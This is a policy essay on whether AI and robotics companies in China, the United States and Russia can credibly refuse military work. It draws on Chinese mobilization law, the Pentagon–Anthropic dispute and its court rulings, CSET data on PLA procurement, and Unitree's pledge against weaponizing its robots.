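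Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei's position. According to a rebuttal of Clarke that Huawei commissioned, the company could sue the government under the Administrative Procedure Law if officials forced it to install spyware. The rebuttal cited a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from acts of the state.

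Chinese firms do sue the government, but most of these cases presumably concern ordinary matters like permits and fines, so their total number doesn't show how a court would treat the security services. No relevant cases seem to exist. Yang found no public example of a company refusing a demand for data, other than by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm, speaking anonymously, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun answered that it was normal to find no precedent because such cases are rare. The absence of cases is consistent with companies always complying, sometimes refusing in private, or seldom receiving such demands.

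The opinions also failed as a commitment in Schelling's sense, because Huawei staked nothing on them. They described the law but did not oblige the company to pay anyone if officials forced it to install a backdoor.

### Why officials still bargain

The main reply to Daum and to Huawei's lawyers is that a gap in a statute protects a company only if someone will make the state respect it. USCC's *Rule by Law* (2023), a chapter from a US congressional commission, warns against mistaking China's more professional legal system for acceptance of the rule of law. Jerome Cohen, a veteran American scholar of Chinese law, writes more bluntly in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police are free to ignore any Chinese law when they see fit.

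This reply is right about the law, but officials who can ignore a statute may still find it more trouble to force a company than to negotiate with it. CNAS gives two examples. When the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi was reluctant at first and then printed the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba both initially refused when the central bank wanted their user data for a credit-scoring programme.

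The examples show that large companies can resist requests for data, but not that they can keep refusing, since Didi did hand over the data. Both requests came from civilian regulators, whom a company can resist without seeming to oppose national defence, and both date from before 2021. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. The fine was not a punishment for the printouts, but every other technology company could see how large a penalty the regulator could impose. Daum has also described control tightening since 2014. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023) reports his view that the vague definitions in the revised law give the authorities more latitude.

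Officials have a reason not to press AI companies that sell abroad into military work. Kania and Laskai point out that visible work for the PLA could become a liability for companies with global ambitions, such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Beijing wants those companies to succeed overseas. But only visible work hurts a company's reputation, so the company and the state can both get what they want if the company helps the PLA in secret. That would be worse for foreign customers than help they knew about.

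### Four ways of saying no

A company can decline military work in four ways, and officials tolerate some of them better than others.

A company can decline military work by not bidding on PLA tenders. This gives officials nothing to react to, since most companies never bid. For the same reason, an outsider cannot tell a company that objects to military work from one that lacks a licence or has better-paid work elsewhere. Kania and Laskai warn that a lack of evidence of a firm's involvement does not confirm that it is uninvolved, and they add that firms with no military business could later have a reason to start.

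A company can delay by agreeing to the work and then doing it slowly or badly, as Didi did with its printouts. An AI developer could assign its weakest engineers or spend months on security reviews. Delay works because officials cannot be sure that it is deliberate. If the developer told foreign customers that it meant to stall, officials would hear of it too and would know the delay was deliberate. The company also usually delivers the work eventually.

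**Limiting a contract.** The company sells a model to the military but rules out certain uses, for instance by allowing translation but not target selection. It then has to enforce the limit against its own country's armed forces. If the model runs on an isolated military network, the company cannot see a breach. If it learns of one, it can complain or stop sending updates, but a lawsuit would put the case before the courts that Clarke describes. Secrecy rules may also prevent it from telling anyone abroad.

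A company could refuse in public by announcing that the PLA asked for its help and that it said no. Foreigners could rely on this more than on any of the quieter methods, because the company would be openly risking its reputation. It is also the method for which Yang found no precedent, other than leaving China. Alibaba's public statements do not go this far. Alibaba denies that it does military work but has not described turning down a request from the PLA, and denying military work does not challenge Beijing.

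The first three methods leave companies real room to decline, but that room depends on keeping officials unsure or unconcerned about what the company is doing. To make a promise to foreigners, a company must state in advance what it will refuse, and officials can read the same statement, which removes their uncertainty too.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the military revenue at stake is 10, the harm from discovery is 200, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. If the company declines quietly, the probability that officials punish it might be only 0.05, and the punishment would cost it 100. Refusing then costs 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 and giving in costs 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the company declines.

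Now suppose that the company has made a public promise and that officials treat a refusal as defiance. They punish it with a probability of 0.9, and the punishment rises to 400 because other firms are watching. The expected loss from refusing is 10 + 0.9 × 400 = 370. The company loses at most 200 by giving in, even if discovery is certain, so it breaks its promise, although it would have refused if it had never made one. The result could differ for a company whose exports matter greatly to Beijing, because officials might choose not to ask, but foreign customers would then be relying on Beijing's restraint.

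The law allows a company to keep a peacetime promise not to sell to the PLA, but official practice makes the promise harder to believe. A developer may well go years without selling to the PLA, but a foreign customer cannot tell whether it refused on principle, lacked a licence or was never asked. Only a company that refused on principle would have reason to keep refusing once the PLA badly wanted its model.

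## The view that every government can compel its firms, tested on the United States

A foreign customer who distrusts a Chinese developer's promise will usually turn to an American developer. But American law also obliges companies to hand over customers' data and keep quiet about it, and it lets the president make them fill the Pentagon's orders before other customers'. People who think every government can compel its firms argue that legal power over companies differs between countries only in degree, so a buyer who worries about what Beijing might order Alibaba to do should also worry about what Washington might order Microsoft to do, even if Washington does not behave like Beijing.

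Microsoft has partly conceded the point. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, who ran public and legal affairs for Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, extended the argument to military AI in March 2026. In an interview reproduced in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026), Jiang warned that American pressure could force companies to put national security before ethics or face sanctions. Jiang was responding to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. The dispute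 is the best test of the view so far, because an American developer tried to withhold some uses of its AI from the military and the government tried to stop it.

### What American law can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to imposing a duty to supply the military. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract that the national defence needs, and to fill it before other orders, if the company is able to do the work. The Pentagon uses this power mostly to get parts and materials ahead of other customers, and by its own estimate places about 300,000 such orders a year. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to order performance.

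This power is wider than its Chinese equivalent in one respect. The president can issue a priority order in peacetime, while a Chinese firm with no military tasks owes priority service only after the state decides to mobilize. An American developer may therefore be legally unable to keep a promise never to work for the Pentagon.

The Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of its ordinary terms, and that a model retrained to accept every request is a product it has never sold. The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers only matters like price and delivery, and that it wants the existing model without the policy. No court has settled the question. The developer's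 case looks stronger against an order to retrain than against an order to sell what it already sells to others.

The government has also used the Act to get information from AI companies. In 2023 President Biden invoked it to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results, a duty much like China's survey of mobilization potential. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

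Under a less familiar power in the Military Selective Service Act, the president can place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. American courts have limited presidential seizures of industry. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court made him return them.

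Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the government direct American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but not the individual targets. A company that receives a directive must comply and keep it secret, but can challenge it before that court. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more kinds of companies. The section probably covers a developer that stores foreigners' conversations with a chatbot.

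The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or court order, wherever the servers are. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft had publicly refused to comply for more than four years and had won in an appeals court in 2016, but it lost when the new law ended the case before the Supreme Court could decide it.

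The view is therefore strong on customer data. An American firm cannot credibly promise to keep a foreign government's data from American authorities, as Carniaux admitted. But neither section 702 nor the CLOUD Act requires a company to sell anything to the armed forces or train a model for them, so the relevant law for military supply is the Defense Production Act.

### Yahoo's secret refusal and Apple's public one

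Yahoo challenged the surveillance power in court before the public knew much about it. In 2007 the government ordered the company to help monitor foreign users without individual warrants, under a temporary forerunner of section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ruled against it in 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied while it appealed. It lost the appeal that August.

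The appeal judges published an edited opinion in January 2009 that left out the company's name. Yahoo could not say it was the company until 2013, and most of the papers came out in 2014. Before 2013, an outsider looking for a named American company that had refused such an order would not have found Yahoo. Refusals in China could stay hidden in the same way. But Yahoo got a hearing before judges who wrote down their reasons, and even in 2009 the public could learn that some company had fought. Nobody has found a comparable opinion from a Chinese court.

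In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system so that agents could guess the passcode without the phone erasing its contents. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused publicly, in an open letter to customers from Tim Cook, its chief executive. Two weeks after the order, a magistrate in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. In March the Justice Department dropped the California case because someone else had unlocked the phone.

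Apple faced no penalty. But because the government withdrew, no higher court decided whether officials can make a company write software against its will. An order to retrain an AI model would raise a similar question. The case also shows that officials have a reason not to press a company when they can get what they want elsewhere, as the FBI could.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

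Anthropic was willing to work for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which both sides accept. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks its target and fires with no human decision.

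These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause letting it and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI.

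Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

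On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. The government was demanding supply from a company it was blacklisting, but this showed little about whether it could compel the company, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act.

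Anthropic then received letters on 4 March making two formal designations, each under a different statute. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, had messaged Amodei about the contract language: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252 of the law on military procurement. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

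The government's case had weakened by then. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act made little sense if officials feared sabotage, since they would have been forcing a suspected saboteur's product into their own systems. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government looked likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

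The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June at Anthropic's request and upheld it.

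On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim as well, because in its view the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions about AI regulation.

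The disagreement comes partly from differences between the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of the public contracts code, the statute in the Washington case, covers the risk that "any person" may do so or may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. A domestic company that builds limits into its own product fits section 4713 more easily.

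The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Lin noted that the known refusals came when the Centers for Disease Control was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and that the company fixed the problem. The disagreement about the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection. These facts make sabotage look far-fetched, but they do less to address the appeals court's worry that a commander might not know in advance what the model would do.

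Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own statements described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

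On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November, so Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the general boycott, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

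### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government has a stronger argument than Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters choose the president, the president commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. A company does not answer to voters. If it can rule out a lawful use, it makes defence policy in private, and another supplier with different values might rule out something else.

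Officers who plan an operation around a model also need to know that it will work on the day. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Pentagon had some reason to fear this uncertainty. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic probably saw this procedure as flexible, but a commander would see it as having to ask a vendor for permission in the middle of a war.

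Anthropic replies that it was describing its own product, that it knows how Claude fails, and that a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. If the Pentagon wanted a model without the limits, it could buy one elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument at the appeal hearing in May. At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach".

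The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the government, and Lin accepted that the government may refuse to buy from the company. In February, according to the local radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman also denied seeking the uses Anthropic had ruled out, which were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell to the military on conditions, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on them.

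The government has the better case on the first point, and a stronger one than its conduct suggests. Any buyer may refuse terms it dislikes, and an army has stronger reasons than most to do so. Anthropic has the better case on the second point, at least on the boycott, because stopping unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic did nothing to make military systems more reliable.

### What the refusal cost

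The case provides rough figures for the revenue at stake and the size of the punishment, which outsiders usually have to guess. The military revenue directly at stake was at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which by that estimate made the threatened punishment at least ten times the size of the contract. Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high because it was asking for an injunction. But more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it in alarm, and at least one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor for work with a federal agency.

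If Anthropic weighed only its losses, it would refuse only if it expected to lose even more by dropping the limits, which is possible. The public would almost certainly have found out, since newspapers were already covering the negotiations. Staff and customers had chosen the company partly for its caution, and it told the court that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. Refusing also brought some benefits. Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store, and the company's annualized revenue reportedly jumped, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Managers may also have accepted a loss on principle.

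The courts reduced the punishment for refusing. Lin's first order came less than four weeks after the president's announcement, before most customers had time to leave. An American firm deciding whether to refuse can therefore multiply the threatened harm by the chance that a judge will let it stand. A Chinese firm has no comparable prospect of relief. This difference matters more than the wording of the statutes, but it is less secure because it depends on how judges rule. If September's decision survives, the next developer to refuse will face a larger expected loss. Anthropic argued in its request for rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

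The September decision also creates a difficulty for any developer that wants its limits to work. The military can ignore a contractual ban without being detected. Training the model to refuse is harder to evade, but the appeals court counted that kind of restriction as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Setting a more effective limit therefore gives the Pentagon a stronger legal case for excluding the developer.

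Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in the same interview as Jiang that punishing a firm for its safety limits encourages the industry to put contracts before constraints. Shortly after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence about Anthropic, which kept a promise despite being punished for it, but little evidence about an American developer that has never faced that choice. A developer that has signed the "any lawful use" clause has given up the kind of limit Anthropic defended.

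### Refusing a foreign military

A company can refuse a foreign military much more easily than its own country's. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

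Microsoft enforced its terms against an Israeli military customer and said so publicly. But Israel could not fine it heavily, jail its managers or threaten its home market, and Washington did not order it to continue. The case shows that an American company will sometimes enforce a use restriction once it learns of a breach, as Microsoft did here from journalists. It does not show that Microsoft would do the same to the Pentagon, just as a Chinese developer's decision to cut off a foreign army would not show how it would treat the PLA.

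### Russia and the speed of legal change

Russia shows how quickly a government can take away firms' choice to refuse military contracts. Federal Law No. 272-FZ, which Vladimir Putin signed on 14 July 2022, lets the government introduce "special economic measures" in support of military operations abroad. Once it does, no company, state-owned or private, may refuse contracts to supply those operations. Parliament passed the bill little more than a week after receiving it. An amendment that September made it a crime for managers to refuse such contracts again after an earlier penalty. The law covers any military operation abroad, so the government could use it even though Russia had not declared war.

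Before that law, a Russian firm outside the defence sector might truthfully have told foreign customers that it had no general duty to accept army contracts for such operations. A buyer who relied on that statement would have had about two weeks to reconsider. In China, too, a law that leaves firms free in peacetime could change at the next session of the legislature. In the United States, Congress overrode Microsoft's victory over the Irish emails, though only after years of open argument.

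Open refusal has been rare in Russia. In the best-known case, Pavel Durov, founder of the social network VKontakte, announced in April 2014 that he had refused to give the FSB, Russia's security service, data on the organizers of Ukrainian protest groups. He lost his post as chief executive that month and left the country.

All three countries claim power over their firms, and the differences between them would narrow in a major war. In peacetime, a company in any of them can suffer for refusing, but only the United States has had firms that refused publicly, argued their case before independent judges and continued doing business at home. Outsiders therefore have reason to believe an American firm's promise somewhat more than a Chinese firm's. That reason is strongest when the company has already refused under pressure, and it does not apply to data that American intelligence agencies can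 demand in secret.

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply the military | None in peacetime for a firm with no military tasks; broad duties after mobilization | The president can require capable firms to accept defence orders at any time; no court has decided whether this overrides an AI developer's use limits | Since July 2022, firms may not refuse contracts for operations abroad once the government introduces special measures |
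| Secrecy | Firms must keep their help to intelligence agencies secret | Firms must keep surveillance directives secret; the Defense Production Act has no general gag, but contracts may be classified | The FSB has direct access to telecoms networks, so a provider may not know what officers take |
| Independent courts | No | Yes, though they often defer on national security | Not in practice |
| Public refusal on record | None known, other than by leaving | Apple in 2016 (data); Anthropic in 2026 (military use) | Durov in 2014 (data), who then left |
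| Penalty for refusing | Up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work; compulsion and fines after mobilization; prison in wartime | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison under the Defense Production Act; exclusion from Pentagon supply chains | Fines, then criminal charges for managers who refuse again |

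## What Chinese AI firms do when the military is buying

Chinese law leaves most firms free to ignore the PLA's tenders in peacetime, so their responses are evidence of what they want. Thousands of them bid. The best data come from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

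### Who bids and who wins

An award notice names the winner of a contract and the organizations that made the three most competitive bids. McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the notices that concerned AI, extracted the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology as AI-related, including language and vision models, driverless vehicles, virtual-reality trainers and logistics systems. Many of the suppliers therefore don't make chatbots or anything similar.

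They found 3,789 organizations that had bid at least once and 1,560 that had won. The true number of bidders must be higher, because the notices leave out anyone who came fourth or lower. The researchers looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's wins as its parent's where the subsidiary named its parent.

Of those 338, 243 were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. Most are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. But 11 of the 15 top winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more.

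The state-owned firms also get the larger contracts. The $535.5 million total comes from the 2,090 notices that give a price. The table gives the figures for the 338 repeat winners.

| Type of supplier | Total value, 2023–2024 | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
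| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

The similar success rates are weak evidence for McFaul and colleagues' view that state-owned firms face real competition, at least for these contracts. The researchers chose organizations that had already won twice, which pushes all three rates up, and the notices omit most losing bids.

The PLA is also buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent. The researchers could not compare whole years because they lacked a set of contracts from early 2023.

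The dataset has two serious limits. It contains no classified contracts, the ones a company would most want to hide. It also relies on companies' own reports of their ownership, which can obscure ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as private, but it took large investments from two regional governments, and its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan.

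iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital went on to win PLA contracts for speech translation and decision support. A parent company that had made such a sale could truthfully tell foreign customers that it held no military contracts, even though its managers profited from them.

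### Why so many firms are willing

A small PLA contract can benefit a company beyond the payment itself. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that completes a public contract may gain access to others that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. These contracts can pay better than civilian work, where open competition cuts margins. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and a better reputation at home.

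Most of these companies have little to lose by selling openly to the PLA. Published notices make the sales public, but that does no harm to a firm that has made no promise to refuse military work and has few foreign customers. The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors were also not under American sanctions. Even some exporters bid openly. JOUAV, a drone maker in Sichuan that claims customers in 40 countries, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Kania and Laskai argue that visible military work can hurt a company abroad. Their point holds for Alibaba, but the risk did not stop JOUAV from bidding.

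The PLA's requests for bids suggest the same thing. A follow-up study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The PLA aimed them especially at vendors that had not worked with it before. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none asked for a major weapons system. But they were explicit about sensitive uses. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The researchers think the PLA was so specific because it wanted to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

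An army that could easily order companies to deliver would have little reason to advertise in this way. The two studies are therefore good evidence for Kania's view that fusion works mainly by attracting suppliers, and they cast doubt on Fortune's description of it as a mandate to collaborate. A few of the 3,789 bidders may have bid because a local official pressured them, but pressure is unlikely to explain thousands of bids on mostly small contracts.

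The data are much less informative about the handful of companies that build China's leading models. If one firm declines to build a drone simulator, another will build it, but the PLA has few alternatives to a leading model. The data also end in December 2024, just before the issue became pressing. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, the following month.

Few newer figures of this kind exist. In November 2026, two US House committees published procurement records that run to July of that year and include tenders naming DeepSeek and Qwen, but the committees picked out individual notices and did not count them all. In an older study, CSET researchers examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, but they included purchases by state-owned defence companies, so the difference between 350 and 2,857 doesn't measure growth.

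### What a missing bid tells outsiders

So many firms bid on PLA contracts that the PLA seldom needs to compel anyone. The number of bidders doesn't show how many firms would refuse if asked, because a firm that declines by not bidding leaves no record.

The point can be put in numbers. Suppose that 5 percent of Chinese AI companies would refuse military work on principle and that none of these ever appears in the notices. Suppose also that, as Chinese experts estimated for private high-tech firms in 2019, only 2 percent of the others do any defence work. The chance that a company with no PLA contracts is a principled refuser is then

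0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.051

A clean record raises an outsider's estimate that a company is unwilling to supply the PLA from 5 percent to only 5.1 percent. It is stronger evidence for a company that the PLA would obviously like to hire. If half of the willing companies of that kind had contracts, the estimate would rise to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5 percent. That is still a poor basis for trust, and secret contracts would lower the estimate because some companies with clean public records would be suppliers.

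Of the 331 repeat winners of military contracts whose headquarters CSET could locate, only five were in Zhejiang, the province that is home to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Unitree. Zhejiang's companies may be less keen on military work, but they may also do better in civilian markets, and the province has fewer of the defence institutes and military universities that surround suppliers in Beijing or Sichuan.

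A tender that attracted no bidders would be closer to evidence of refusal. Neither CSET study counts such tenders, and low prices or impossible deadlines would explain many of them. Outsiders have to study a particular company to learn anything about its willingness to supply the military.

### Unitree's pledge

Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots, is the best available test because it made a public promise and its products then appeared in PLA exercises. It makes machines rather than AI models, but its promise also covered its software.

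Unitree had already faced the question once, in August 2022, when a robot that looked very like its Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at a Russian defence fair. Co-founder Chen Li told the South China Morning Post that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support any military application. Unitree could not trace how the robot had got there, and blamed resellers.

Two months later Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers. The signatories promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and added that "we will not support others to do so" (Michigan Tech, *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). They also promised to review customers' intended applications carefully "when possible", according to Kharon, a company that investigates corporate ties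 to sanctioned parties. The letter had no penalty for a breach and no one assigned to check compliance.

Armed Unitree robots have since appeared with Chinese soldiers several times:

- In May 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV showed robot dogs at Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. The PLA brought two, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms, as Janes reported. One carried an automatic rifle, and the brand name Unitree was clearly visible on it, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*.
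- In April 2025 the PLA released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a dog with a rifle on its back fired at a target beside running soldiers. Kharon identified the logo of Unitree's Go2.
- In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree dogs, one of which launched a rocket across an athletics field. State media said that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration together.

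DW found that a widely shared clip of Unitree's humanoid robots in a shooting drill was made with AI. But the PLA, the state broadcaster and the college published the footage above themselves.

Unitree responded in an August 2025 statement that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications (Sun 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). The company has also said that it does not sell to China's military. Kharon could not establish how the PLA got the robots.

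Unitree's account is more plausible than it might sound. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters investigation (Martina, 2026), describes US Marines attaching a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in 2023 and firing it remotely, and nobody supposes that Unitree helped them. Its Go2 sells for about $1,600, and the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, so any army can buy one and mount a gun on it. The footage therefore does not prove that Unitree weaponized its robots or helped the PLA to do so.

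Unitree's promise to review customers is harder to defend. Kharon found in procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. North University of China, known for its work on PLA weapons, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The phrase is also the formal name of an academic discipline in China, so it might describe a department rather than a plan to arm the robots. Still, a supplier that was reviewing intended applications had good reason to ask. Unitree promised to review customers only "when possible", and outsiders cannot tell whether it tried, so it is hard to say that it broke its word.

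Unitree said that about 80 percent of the four-legged robots it sold in 2024 went to research, education and consumers, and the rest to industry, according to Chen, in *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4*. These figures don't show how many went to military-linked buyers, because a university that designs missiles counts as research and education. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said Unitree had also supplied Chinese police with robots for surveillance, which the pledge did not forbid.

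Sun argues that Unitree "isn't really lying", and that this is the problem. On Sun's account, nobody ordered the firm to serve the PLA. The state gave it tax breaks and a favoured status, and universities with defence work bought its robots through ordinary channels. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then named Unitree's founder vice chair of a committee on humanoid robot standards that also includes defence institutes. Each step made commercial sense, and together they brought the military to the firm.

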